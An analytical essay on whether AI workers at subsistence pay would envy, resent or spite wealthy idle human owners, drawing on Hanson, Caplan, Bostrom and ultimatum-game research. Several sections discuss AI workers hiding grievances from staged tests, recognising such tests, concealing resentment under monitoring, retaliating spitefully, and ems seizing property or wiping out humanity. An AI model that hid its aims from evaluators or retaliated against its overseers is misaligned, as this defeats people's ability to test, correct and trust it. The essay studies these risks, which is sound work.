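# Would AI workers living at subsistence envy and resent wealthy humans who do not work?

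## The scenario: AI workers at subsistence, humans living on property

Some economists expect that AI systems able to do all the work humans now do would end up poor. An AI worker is an AI agent that is paid for its work and can be copied. Because copies are cheap, they argue, AI workers would multiply until each earned only subsistence pay, which just covers the cost of running it, mainly hardware and electricity. Humans could meanwhile stop working and live well on income from land, shares and machines. An idle owner is a human who lives this way.

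People who work hard for little have often envied and resented those who live well without working. Whether AI workers would do the same depends on which dispositions survive the competition that made them poor, so this section starts with how that competition works.

### Why copying pushes pay down to running cost

Suppose an AI worker earns 2 units a day drafting contracts, and its hardware and electricity cost 1 unit a day. Anyone who starts a second copy and hires it out gains about 1 unit a day, so sooner or later someone does. The copies compete for customers, and as more are made, the pay for drafting falls. Copying remains profitable until pay has fallen to the running cost. This can happen even if nobody wants it and most workers or their owners decline to make copies, as long as a few keep copying.

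In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson worked out the argument for "uploads", computer models of particular human brains, which he later called ems (brain emulations). He too imagined a contract lawyer. She would agree to be copied if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. If wages were well above that minimum, the copy could borrow the price of its own computer and repay the loan from its earnings. Even if many uploads refused to be copied, those who agreed would keep copying until the wage of every contract lawyer fell close to the lowest that any of them would take. Many of the earlier lawyers would lose their work even though the number of lawyers had risen, and copies of a single person would make up much of the profession.

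In this account, wages could stop falling if almost no capable upload thought another copy worth making at so low a wage. Otherwise they would fall to subsistence, the point at which a poorer worker becomes so much less productive that it can no longer pay for its own upkeep. Hanson expected that reluctance to copy would not stop the fall, because the few uploads willing to live on the least would be the ones that multiply.

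Hanson later gave a formula for the resulting wage in an interview for Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. The wage is the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training an em for the job divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. The training cost per em becomes tiny when many copies share it. For example, training that costs a million units adds a thousandth of a unit to each wage if a billion copies share it. By the time of his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson was describing an economy in which wages barely cover the cost of existing, while humans have all retired and are collectively rich and getting richer. He summarised this economy in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016).

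Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason University, summarized the scenario in Econlib's *What the Future Holds* (2011) as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots." Thomas Malthus argued that population growth keeps wages at subsistence, while Julian Simon argued that growing populations make people richer. On Caplan's reading, both can be right at once because humans own land, capital and a great many robots, while the robots have only their wages.

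### What would have to be true

The copying argument shows that an AI worker's pay and its running cost will meet, but not at what level. Pay can fall to the running cost, or rising hardware and electricity prices can bring the running cost up to the level of pay. These two cases look very different to a human.

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. Human wages there converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources needed to reproduce the work, meaning what those computers could earn in their best other use. According to the summary in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), total human wages in the model end no lower than they were before such AI existed, even as labour's share of all income shrinks towards zero. An AI worker in the same economy is still at subsistence because renting its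 hardware at the going price absorbs its pay, while a human keeps the wage because they pay no rent for their brain.

Matthew Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) is more pessimistic about humans. AI that can replace any worker would hugely increase the supply of labour, and each extra worker adds less than the last unless tools and buildings multiply too. Some of these, such as railway networks, grow much more slowly than the supply of chips. If every input could grow at the same rate, wages would hold steady, and faster innovation might raise them for a time. But Barnett argues that in the long run innovation reaches physical limits while land and energy stay scarce, so wages fall to the least a worker needs to keep going. For an AI, that is the cost of its energy, which may be less than the cost of what a human body needs. He guesses there is about a one in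 three chance that human wages fall below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

The same pressure lowers what AI can earn. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) proves this for the limiting case in which AI substitutes perfectly for human labour. Each additional unit of AI reduces the value of the next unit of work, so AI's earnings fall along with the human wage.

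Partial automation need not have any of these effects. Autor and Kausik (2026) prove in *Resolving the automation paradox* that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, automation can raise wages while cutting labour's share of output, so long as that share starts above a certain level. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages also rise with computer productivity at first and fall only once machines do most jobs. The scenario therefore applies to an economy in which AI does nearly all essential work, and some economists doubt that this will happen. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that humans would keep essential physical jobs, and a positive share of income, if robots needed enormous computing power to do them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that the lasting bottleneck will be human checking of what AI produces. These objections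 affect whether humans would be idle, but they give little reason to expect higher pay for AI workers, because copies would compete with one another even if humans had to approve their work.

A limit on copying could protect that pay. Hanson's argument assumes that nobody forcibly prevents copying and that the uploads willing to copy themselves are too numerous to collude. He allowed that a family of copies might decide centrally how many of itself to make, so that it could charge more than its running cost and recover the expense of training. A company with sole control of a good AI model could do the same today, but the company would get the surplus. Minimum wages might also protect pay, but Hanson told Gizmodo that employers would evade them with hidden copies and that enforcement might have to be draconian.

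The other half of the scenario, humans living in comfort, depends on who owns what. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) argues that AI can make software and automated production cheaper while land, location and energy connections stay scarce, and that a model that leaves out ownership cannot show who receives the resulting rents. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect the share of income going to owners of capital to approach 100% under full automation. They note that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or less than none, and that some 42% held no shares as of 2022. Without heavy taxes on capital, they think, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs. Hanson advised people in 1994 to diversify early, because a person with a fair spread of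 assets "could stop working, yet get richer and richer", while a person with only labour to sell could not. The idle owners might therefore be most of humanity or a small part of it.

### A worked example

Suppose an economy has 1,000 AI workers and 10 humans who own all the property. Each worker earns 1 unit, exactly its running cost. Income from property is 30% of all income, the middle of the 20 to 40% range that Trammell and Patel give for the developed world historically. The workers' 1,000 units are the other 70%, so total income is 1,000 ÷ 0.7, or about 1,429 units. The humans receive the remaining 429 or so. Each gets about 43 units without working, about 43 times a worker's pay. Some of the 429 is rent that the workers pay for their hardware out of their wages.

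The route to this point matters too. Suppose total income follows the kind of formula used in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, $Y = K^{0.3}N^{0.7}$, where $N$ is the number of AI workers and $K$ is the stock of property. Competition then gives property 30% of income at any number of workers. Hold $K$ fixed at the level where 1,000 workers earn 1 unit each, and vary $N$:

| AI workers | Pay per worker | Total income | Income per owner | Owner's income ÷ worker's pay |
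|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.00 | 285 | 8.6 | 4 |
| 500 | 1.23 | 879 | 26.4 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1,429 | 42.9 | 43 |
| 2,000 | 0.81 | 2,321 | 69.6 | 86 |

At 100 workers, a new copy earns twice its cost, so copying continues. At 2,000, workers cannot pay for their electricity, so some shut down. The economy settles at 1,000 workers. As the number grows from 100 to 1,000, each worker's pay halves and each owner's income rises fivefold, though the owners do nothing and take nothing that a worker previously held.

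The figure of 43 depends on the assumptions. It would be 25 with a property share of 20% and 67 with a share of 40%. If the 10 humans shared their property with 90 others who had none, each of the 100 would get about 4 units. In all these cases, each human gets more than an AI worker, without working.

### Who holds the pay

The example assumes that AI workers may earn and keep money, which no legal system now allows. If the 10 humans owned the workers outright, they would still end up with 429 units, because they would collect all 1,429 and spend 1,000 on keeping the workers running. Hanson made a similar point to Gizmodo, saying that supply and demand cannot settle whether ems would be slaves or citizens, and that slavery yields little profit when wages are near subsistence.

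Legal status does change who decides how a worker uses its labor and pay. A worker that owns its pay can turn down a job, save, buy a share of the property, finance a copy of itself or put money into a common fund, while a worker that is property needs its owner's permission to do any of these.

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that AI systems with human-level abilities be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries, as corporations can. They write that under present law an AI cannot make an enforceable contract, and its owner may take whatever it earns and delete it for disobeying.

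Their reason is human safety. They model humans and capable AIs with conflicting goals as two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. If both hold back, each gets 3,000. If one attacks alone, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. They argue that a right not to be deleted would not reliably fix this, because it only moves value from humans to AIs, and AIs would have reason to doubt that humans would honour it. Trade creates new value. If enforceable contracts let each side gain 3 from every exchange, after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, and peace becomes the better policy for both.

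That last step is harder to support if AI workers earn only subsistence pay. In the model, the AI gains as much from each trade as the human does. But copies competing for work would bid their gain down towards zero, and at a hundredth of a unit per exchange it would take 500,000 exchanges to reach 5,000. The model also counts only what each side earns. An AI worker that cared how much less it earned than the owner would judge the same trades differently.

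### Envy, resentment and spite

A worker on 1 unit might react to an owner on 43 with envy, resentment or spite, which people often don't distinguish in everyday speech. Envy is pain at another's advantage, with a wish to match it (benign envy) or see it removed (malicious envy). Resentment is anger at an advantage held to be unjust, so it depends on a norm. Spite is willingness to accept a loss to make someone else worse off.

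John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) gives the classic account of the difference between envy and resentment. Rawls treats resentment as a moral feeling, so people who resent having less must be prepared to argue that unjust institutions or wrongdoing by others produced the difference, whereas envy needs no such argument. He also counted a willingness to give something up, as long as the better-off lose too, as part of hostile envy. It is more useful to treat that willingness separately, as spite, because it is the part that requires a sacrifice from the worker, and an experiment can measure how much the worker will sacrifice.

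The example shows how resentment, envy and spite differ. Suppose an owner turns out to have earned the property through a lifetime of useful inventions. Resentment based on the norm that reward should follow contribution ought to fade, but envy could remain because the owner is still 42 units ahead. Now suppose the worker can spend a tenth of a unit to destroy five units of the owner's income. Doing so would be spite, whatever the motive. It would also be a serious sacrifice, since a worker at exactly subsistence has nothing to spare and would have to run for less of the day.

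Whether AI systems feel pain or anger is an open question. Caplan ended his 2011 post by suggesting that robots without minds would feel no more envy than his toaster does, and that humans could then look forward to an extremely bright future. That follows only if robots must feel envy to act enviously. A negotiating agent that rejects profitable terms because the owner's share is too large costs the owner the same amount whether it is angry or has merely learned to respond that way. Salib and Goldstein similarly set mental states aside because their model deals with how AIs behave in pursuit of goals, and behaviour can be observed. For AI workers, then, "envy", "resentment" and "spite" can refer to the behaviour that accompanies those feelings in people.

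### What selection might favour

Whether conduct of that kind persists will depend on selection, the process by which some dispositions spread to more copies than others. In an economy of AI workers, selection would act in three places.

Developers select for the traits they want when they train an AI system and when they decide which version to keep. Salib and Goldstein argue that a company whose AI shares 40% of the company's goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. Developers would have an obvious reason to remove any grievance against the owner, provided they can detect it.

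A firm that cannot hire the best human candidate takes the next one. But if the best worker can be copied a million times, the second best may find no work, which is why Hanson told MIT's interviewer that most ems (brain emulations) would be copies of the best few hundred humans. Small differences in how a worker behaves on the job could therefore determine whether it is copied in large numbers.

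Each new copy needs hardware, so workers whose behaviour brings in the money for more copies come to dominate. Hanson expected this to favour the values that earn a line of copies the most money in the long run. Uploads reluctant to copy themselves would dwindle, while those that copied themselves because they enjoyed it would multiply at first and then lose out. He added that investors would speed up this selection by lending to capable people with "extreme and pliable" values. Caplan later asked on Econlib (2016) why employers would not simply copy the most uncomplaining humans they could find.

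Developers, the firms that use AI workers, and competition between lines of copies may favor different dispositions. A developer may want an agent that never objects to its share, while a firm that needs an agent to bargain with its suppliers may prefer one that does object. A line of copies that kept a little more of its earnings could use the money to grow faster than its rivals.

People hold four positions on whether AI workers in this scenario would envy and resent the humans. The first is that competition would remove envy and grievance, because a worker that spends time or pay on them loses its place to a copy that does not. The second is that a sense of unfairness benefits a worker, because one known to refuse bad offers, even at a loss to itself, will receive better ones. The third is that shared resentment holds a coalition of workers together when each member could gain by breaking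 ranks. The fourth is that AI models learn from human writing, which is full of complaints against the idle rich, and may carry the grievance into their work whether or not it benefits them.

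## The view that competition would remove envy

An AI worker at subsistence has almost nothing left after paying for its hardware and electricity. If it spends working time comparing its income with an idle owner's, or turns down a job because the owner's share looks too large, it earns too little to pay its bills, while a copy that does neither can still pay them. Under the wage formula that Hanson gave Gizmodo, a worker has no spare income to cover the earnings lost to a grievance, meaning envy or resentment that affects what a worker does.

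This argument assumes that holding a grievance harms the worker in some way, and that the harm outweighs any benefit the grievance brings. The evidence for the first assumption is mostly about humans.

### What envy costs in attention and effort

*The Cognitive Consequences of Envy* (Hill, DelPriore and Vaughan, 2011) reports four studies of how envy affects attention, memory and self-control. In the earlier studies, people who felt envy paid closer attention to information about others and remembered more of it. In the last study, with 152 participants, those who remembered more about a person they envied gave up sooner on a difficult anagram puzzle, while remembering more about a neutral person made no such difference. The researchers concluded that envy may use up a limited supply of self-control and leave less for other tasks.

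The finding makes it plausible that envy distracts people from work, but it does not show how much output is lost. The explanation is less certain than the finding, because many psychologists now doubt that self-control runs down with use. A large replication project led by Martin Hagger in 2016 found almost no such effect. Benign envy may even raise output, since a person who wants to match a rival has a reason to work harder. But envy can also lead people to withhold effort, as when workers in pay experiments produced less because their co-workers earned more.

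An AI worker could lose output more directly. Language models process text in small units called tokens, and each token takes paid computing time. A worker that used one token in 50 to think about the owner's income would produce about 2% less on the same hardware. The 2% is an assumption, used here to illustrate how quickly competition could act.

### How fast a 2% cost removes a disposition

Imagine a calm line of workers and an envious line, identical except that envy costs 2% of output. Each line makes new copies in proportion to what it produces. In every round, the number of envious workers for each calm one falls to 98% of what it was. If the ratio starts at $r_0$ and envy costs a share $c$ of output, the ratio after $n$ rounds is

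$$r_n = r_0(1-c)^n$$

With $c = 0.02$, about 13% of the starting ratio is left after 100 rounds, and less than 0.1% after 350. The result depends heavily on the size of the cost:

| Cost of envy (share of output) | Rounds for the ratio to halve | Left after 100 rounds | Left after 350 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 90% | 70% |
| 0.5% | 138 | 61% | 17% |
| 2% | 34 | 13% | 0.08% |
| 5% | 14 | 0.6% | almost none |

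If a round took a day, 350 rounds would take less than a year, and rounds might be much shorter. Hanson told MIT IDE that most ems would be "spurs", copies that run for only a few hours before they end or retire.

Bankruptcy could act faster still. In the earlier worked example, copying pushed pay down from 2 units to the running cost of 1. Suppose an envious worker earns 2% less than a calm one at each stage:

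| Calm worker's pay | Envious worker's pay | Calm worker's surplus | Envious worker's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 1.23 | 1.205 | 0.23 | 0.205 |
| 1.02 | 0.9996 | 0.02 | −0.0004 |
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 0 | −0.02 |

When pay is twice the running cost, envy takes 4% of a worker's surplus. When pay exceeds the running cost by only 2%, envy takes slightly more than the whole surplus. At exact subsistence, an envious worker falls short by 0.02 units in every round, so savings worth a tenth of a round's running cost would keep it going for five rounds. When pay reaches subsistence, each owner has 43 times a worker's income, up from 4 times at the start. The income gap would therefore be widest when envy most threatened the AI workers' survival.

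Both calculations assume that the two lines differ only in envy. An envious line that is 3% more productive for other reasons would still be about 1% more productive than the other overall, because 1.03 × 0.98 is about 1.01. Envy would then spread along with that advantage until somebody produced a version that had the advantage without the envy.

The calculations also assume that calm workers stay calm. If 0.1% of calm copies became envious in each round, envious workers would settle at about 5% of the population, which is that 0.1% divided by the 2% disadvantage of envy. Copying software exactly should keep accidental changes rare, but retraining the workers on new data could bring envy back.

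### Why envy's long history may be a poor guide

An obvious difficulty for this argument is that living on near-subsistence wages did not rid humans of envy. In a passage that Caplan quotes from *The Age of Em*, Hanson points out that almost all humans lived on such wages until a few hundred years ago.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason to expect a different result in future. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he imagined uploads that could copy themselves and alter their own minds. Those that gave up art, play and friendship for constant work could earn more and multiply faster than the rest. In a more extreme case, minds would hand over so much of their thinking to specialised modules that no conscious person remained. Bostrom argued that these valuable features evolved under particular conditions and were not guaranteed to survive under new ones. He thought that, under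 some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could protect them. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*, summarises a similar point, that artificial minds may lack consciousness in the long run if it is not the most effective way for them to earn wages.

The same reasoning applies to envy. Envy may have helped a villager win a larger share of the harvest, and the number of children the villager had did not depend on an employer's assessment of their work. AI workers would reproduce through their earnings, so envy would have to raise those earnings by at least as much as it cost. Bostrom worried about losing things that people value, whereas most owners would be glad to lose their workers' envy. But if a limit on copying left workers enough surplus to keep friendship, they could also keep envy.

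Hanson predicted in 1994 that evolved values would lead most uploads to value life even when it was hard or short. But a worker could be glad to exist on 1 unit and still mind that an owner has 43.

### Caplan's case for docile workers

Bostrom's process works without anyone planning it, but Caplan expects owners to choose calm workers from the start. He gave his reasons in July 2016 during an argument with Hanson about *The Age of Em*.

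Caplan argued that most people would not see ems as human, so the law would not protect them. The humans who made the first ems would decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies would wake up in. Without moral or legal barriers, they would follow their own interests and could enslave the ems. He thought the only selfish reason for employers to treat ems better than slaves would be that employers usually do not know how much a worker can do.

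Caplan, in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, explained why this ignorance matters. An owner who threatened to execute everyone whose output fell below the 90th percentile would have to kill 90% of the workforce, including people who were doing their best. Copying would solve the owner's problem. An employer could create a few dozen copies of a worker, put them under extreme pressure, record what they achieved and hold every later copy to that standard. Caplan thought human control would last because ems, "like farm animals", would be bred for docility and would have little tendency to organise a rebellion. (Farm animals are an awkward comparison, since breeding for output alone has sometimes made animals more aggressive.)

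In *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan added that docile slaves save their owners money, because the owners don't have to frighten them into obedience. This is why slave owners used to send rebellious people to "breakers". An em's owner could get the same result by copying a person who was already docile. Even a small saving can matter, because a worker with a 2% surplus becomes unprofitable if supervising it costs 2% of its output.

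Owners would also have a reason to pay for docility even if it did not raise daily output, because docile ems would be less likely to seize human property. Ems would run so fast that, by Caplan's reckoning, a 0.5% chance of seizure in each em generation would add up to about a 40% chance in a single human year. That implies about 100 generations a year, since 0.995^100 is about 0.6.

Caplan thought that whether workers accepted the arrangement would depend on their psychology. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he predicted that ems with human-like minds would "probably do terrible things" to the first generation of humans to meet them. He noted that they would vastly outnumber humans, who would hold most of the wealth and contribute nothing to the economy. If the ems were "robot-like", he thought, humans would remain in charge. His confidence therefore depends on owners copying people who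 would make robot-like ems. Hanson, who expected ems to stay human, did not rule out disaster either. After a public debate between them, Caplan (2016) reported Hanson's estimate as a 30% chance that ems would exterminate humanity within a year. Hanson replied that he had meant at most 30%.

### Hanson's reply: productive people are not docile

Hanson accepted that a competitive economy would favor the most productive workers, but he expected those workers to have full human personalities. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he argued that the best available evidence comes from the most productive people today or in history, and that the ones he knew were nothing like robots. While writing his book, he drew on dozens of articles about what correlates with high productivity and found nothing that identified robot-like workers as the most productive.

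Caplan had first said that if he was right about which people owners would copy, at least 90% of the book's details were wrong. After Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, Caplan lowered the figure to 80%. Hanson excluded the quotations he thought Caplan had misread or not really judged, and counted 12 disagreements among the remaining 19, or 63%. Half of those 12 came from Caplan's belief that ems would be robot-like. As Hanson described Caplan's view, ems would never disagree with each other, would form groups only on command, and would be upset only by disappointing their masters. Such workers could hardly resent an owner. Caplan himself put it more mildly, writing that a large majority of ems would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality".

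In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson looked for data on whether slave owners valued docility and found none. Personality researchers group docility with passivity, which tends to go with neuroticism, and neurotic people are less productive in most jobs. Hanson concluded that neither employers today nor past slave owners put much emphasis on docility.

However, Hanson's own summary of slave prices in the US South gives Caplan some support. Buyers paid more when the seller guaranteed that a person would not run away, and less when the owner had chosen to sell than when the owner had to. The lower price suggests that buyers suspected hidden faults, which may have included a tendency to resist. Hanson's review was also quick, and the economic historian Bradley Hansen objected in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that some of its statements were wrong and others open to challenge. Hansen began with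 the claim that slaves were about 10% of the population of the US South, when the 1860 census recorded about a third.

The two economists also disagreed about whether fear can produce skilled work. Hanson thought that threats of pain were useful only for the most routine physical labour. Caplan replied that most research on motivation covers people who are free to quit, and he pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked under threat of death and built a bomb quickly. Those scientists may also have cared about their country or their physics, so it is unclear how much of their effort came from fear.

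In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson argued that owners would put docility ahead of other qualities only if rebellion was frequent and expensive. In that case, slaves would be a poor investment compared with free workers, and extreme docility would make them worse at many jobs. He concluded that most ems would probably not be slaves. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he traced the whole dispute to Caplan's belief that competition turns workers into docile slaves, because that arrangement produces the most, unless strong moral feelings prevent it.

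Hanson makes the stronger case about personality, at least for work that needs initiative. But a worker could be ambitious, sociable and inventive without minding that a stranger is rich. Employers could avoid envy without using robots if they found a few outstanding people who do not care about other people's unearned wealth, and such people probably exist. So envy of idle owners could disappear even if Hanson is right about how human the workers would be.

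### Grievances that stay dormant

An AI worker might hold a grievance for years without acting on it. A neural network of a given size takes the same computing time per token whether or not training has left a grievance in it, so the grievance reduces output only when it changes what the worker does. If it reduced output by 2% in one round of competition out of every 100, the ratio of envious to calm workers would still be about 93% of its starting value after 350 rounds. If every copy in a profession came from the same source and carried the same dormant grievance, there would be no calm rivals to replace them.

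Defenders of the view can reply that waiting takes some effort, because a worker has to keep checking whether the time to act has come. Owners could also look for the grievance by running copies through staged situations in which acting against the owner seems to benefit the worker, and discarding the lines that take the opportunity. The cost per worker would be low because, as with training, it would be spread across all the copies. If Caplan's 40% is anywhere near right, owners would have strong reason to pay for such tests. But the tests would detect only what their designers thought to stage, and a capable worker may recognise a staged opportunity. Ordinary competition does little against a dormant grievance, so removing it would depend on how good these tests were.

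### What buyers can see

Buyers choose workers by their results and behaviour. If they reject workers that complain, some of the remaining workers may have learned to keep quiet. Caplan's method of testing copies under life-or-death pressure might make this worse, since a resentful worker would have a strong reason to hide its feelings during the test.

Watching workers closely afterwards could be difficult. Commenting on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey calculated that an owner who checked on an em once a day would leave it alone for three or four years of its own time. He compared this to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago. Top managers, running faster, might work for perhaps millennia between checks. A reader of Hanson's review pointed out that if ems earn only 0.1% more than subsistence, monitoring that costs 0.1% uses up the whole surplus.

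Competition can remove envy without monitoring, though. An envious worker that produces 2% less loses customers even if nobody knows why its output is low. A hidden grievance would survive competition only if it didn't reduce measurable output, which is most likely in jobs where output is hard to measure, such as managing other workers or making long-term plans. Grievance would therefore last longest among workers with a lot of discretion, who are also best placed to harm an owner.

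### Jobs that involve negotiation

Hanson's list of work for which docility is a poor fit included persuading others, which is much of what a negotiator does.

Suppose a sense of fairness lowers an AI worker's output by 2% in every job but raises it by 10% when the worker is negotiating. A worker that spends a fifth of its time negotiating would break even, because a fifth of 10% is 2%. But a firm could use copies with a sense of fairness for negotiating and copies without it for everything else, so the trait would survive in only a fifth of the work.

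Someone who expects envy to vanish altogether can answer that an agent can judge fairness without being bothered by unfairness. A negotiator has to predict which offers the other side will refuse and explain convincingly why an offer is too low. Human lawyers do this for clients much richer than themselves. An owner would ideally want an agent that bargains hard over a supplier's price but accepts its own pay without complaint.

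Whether an owner could get such an agent depends on why suppliers give way to it. If its arguments persuade them, a calm worker that understands fairness well would be enough. If they give way because they believe it would walk away from a profitable deal, the owner needs a worker that is willing to lose money over an unfair split. That worker might apply the same standard to its own pay, where the split is 43 to 1.

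## The view that a sense of unfairness pays because it makes refusals believable

If buyers expect a worker to walk away from an unfair split, they have a reason to offer it more, so it can earn more than a calm worker without ever refusing anything. Several economists think human anger at unfair treatment works this way. They see a sense of unfairness as a commitment device, meaning anything that makes a threat or promise believable by making it hard or impossible to go back on.

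### The ultimatum game

Economists study such refusals with the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing.

Suppose the sum is 10 and both players care only about money. A responder who is offered 1 can have 1 or nothing, so she takes it. The proposer knows this and offers as little as possible. The responder could announce beforehand that she will refuse anything below 4, and if the proposer believed her, he would offer 4. Güth and Kocher explain in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (2013) that any split can be an equilibrium if the responder has a fixed minimum and the proposer meets it. In an equilibrium, neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Game theorists discard nearly all of these equilibria, because a responder who only wants money has no reason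 to carry out her threat once the proposer has made a low offer.

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, had real people play the game for sums of 4 to 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, 7 of the 21 proposers offered half, and the average offer was 37%. When the players came back a week later, the proposers had become greedier. Only 2 of the 21 offered half, and the average fell to 32%. Responders refused 5 of the 21 offers, which left those proposers with nothing.

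Many later experiments found the same pattern. Proposers typically offer 40 to 50%, and responders refuse more often as the offer shrinks. Larger sums change little, and the pattern held in Indonesia even when the sum was worth about three months' income. Practice does not teach people to accept low offers either. In an experiment Güth and Kocher describe, people played 100 rounds with changing partners, and offers and demands quickly settled on an equal split.

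Most of these players were university students. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. People played once, anonymously, for the equivalent of a day's wages or more. Average offers ranged from 26% to 58%, a much wider spread than among students. Responders differed just as much. Hadza foragers in Tanzania refused 9 of the 21 offers of 20% or less. The Tsimane of Bolivia refused none of 70 offers, though almost half of these were for 30% or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half about as often as they refused low ones.

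People tended to play more generously in societies where they traded more in markets and where cooperation brought larger rewards in daily life. A person's age, sex or wealth did not consistently explain how they played. In about half of the societies, responders behaved much like people who cared only about money. So a readiness to refuse is common among humans, but it varies with how people live, and these results don't imply that every capable mind must have it. Developers can shape an AI worker's dispositions in training, so it matters whether this one is advantageous.

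### The smallest share a responder accepts

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), described these refusals with a formula for inequity aversion, a preference against unequal outcomes that is strong enough for a person to give up some income to avoid them. For two players $i$ and $j$ who earn $x_i$ and $x_j$, player $i$'s satisfaction is

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \beta_i \max(x_i - x_j, 0)$$

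The number $\alpha$ measures how much the player minds being behind, and $\beta$ how much they mind being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that $\beta$ is never larger than $\alpha$, so people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead. They also assume that $\beta$ is below 1, so nobody throws away money just to stop being richer.

Now let the sum be 1 and the responder's share $s$, with $s$ less than half. The proposer keeps $1-s$, so the responder is behind by $1-2s$, and accepting gives her $s - \alpha(1-2s)$. Refusing gives both players nothing, so there is no gap to mind and her satisfaction is 0. She accepts if

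$$s - \alpha(1-2s) \geq 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad s \geq \frac{\alpha}{1+2\alpha}$$

The smallest share she accepts is 25% with $\alpha = 0.5$, 33% with $\alpha = 1$, and 40% with $\alpha = 2$. This minimum stays below half however large $\alpha$ becomes. When the sum is 10, a responder with $\alpha = 2$ refuses anything below 4, so a proposer who cares mainly about his own money and knows her $\alpha$ will offer exactly 4.

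The formula also implies that a person will give up 1 unit to bring down someone richer if the richer person loses at least $(1+\alpha)/\alpha$ units, which is 1.5 when $\alpha = 2$. So inequity aversion can produce spite, but only when each unit given up takes enough from the richer person.

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, responders dislike inequality itself, whoever caused it. Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, proposed instead that people get angry when others show that they lack even a minimal concern for them. Some of the experiments that Güth and Kocher review fit this better. When proposers could remain ignorant of what a responder would earn, responders accepted almost every offer, perhaps because an ignorant proposer has not shown himself to be greedy. In another experiment, players bid at an auction for the two roles. The proposer's role sold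 for about twice as much as the responder's, offers settled near a third of the money, and hardly anyone split it equally. People seem to adjust what they consider fair according to what the other side has done or paid.

The two accounts differ as envy differs from resentment. An AI worker that minded only ill will would have little reason to object to subsistence pay set by competition among thousands of copies, because no single person would have chosen to be mean.

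### Anger as a commitment device

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. If the other side knows that you cannot accept less than 4, it has to offer 4 or lose the deal. Schelling was mostly interested in deliberate ways of doing this, such as making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.

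Jack Hirshleifer, also an economist, suggested in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) that emotions do this for people without any planning. A person who gets angry enough will punish someone who wronged them even when doing so leaves them worse off, and a grateful person will return a favor when nothing forces them to. Others can therefore believe the angry person's threats and the grateful person's promises.

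Robert Frank developed the idea in *Passions within Reason* (1988). In one of his examples, a thief considers stealing a man's briefcase. Going to court would cost the owner more in lost earnings than the briefcase is worth, so the thief can steal it safely if he expects the owner to weigh the cost, but he leaves it alone if he expects the owner to be furious enough to go to court anyway. Frank saw that the argument depends on the thief being able to tell which kind of owner he has met. He thought people can often tell, because faces and voices show feelings in ways that are hard to fake.

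The refusals in the experiments look like products of emotion. Güth and Kocher report that responders refused fewer unfair offers when experimenters made them wait before answering. This is awkward for the theory, because a proposer could defeat the threat by giving the responder time to calm down. The problem would be greater for a brain emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a person, since it would have more than three days of its own time to calm down while a human took five minutes to reply.

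Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton apply the argument to AI in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. They use "spite" to mean an agent's wish to frustrate what others want as an end in itself, at least under some conditions, and they include vengefulness in it. They suggest that training might select for spite because other agents give way more often when they expect costly retaliation. They add that spite could become excessive, because if everyone always believes a threat, nobody carries it out during training, and so training does not weed out punishments that are far too harsh. An AI worker known for refusing bad offers might therefore be disposed to retaliate much more harshly than bargaining ever required.

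### When owners can recognise a refuser

Suppose an owner and a worker can gain 10 units from a job, after paying the worker's running cost. The owner offers a compliant worker 1, and it accepts. Another worker refuses anything below 4. With probability $p$, the owner recognises this and offers 4. Otherwise the owner mistakes it for a compliant worker and offers 1, which it refuses, and both sides get nothing. On average the refuser earns $4p$, which is more than the compliant worker's 1 when $p$ is above 1/4.

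| Chance that owners recognise the refuser | Refuser's average gain | Compliant worker's gain | Owner's average gain from the refuser | Owner's gain from the compliant worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

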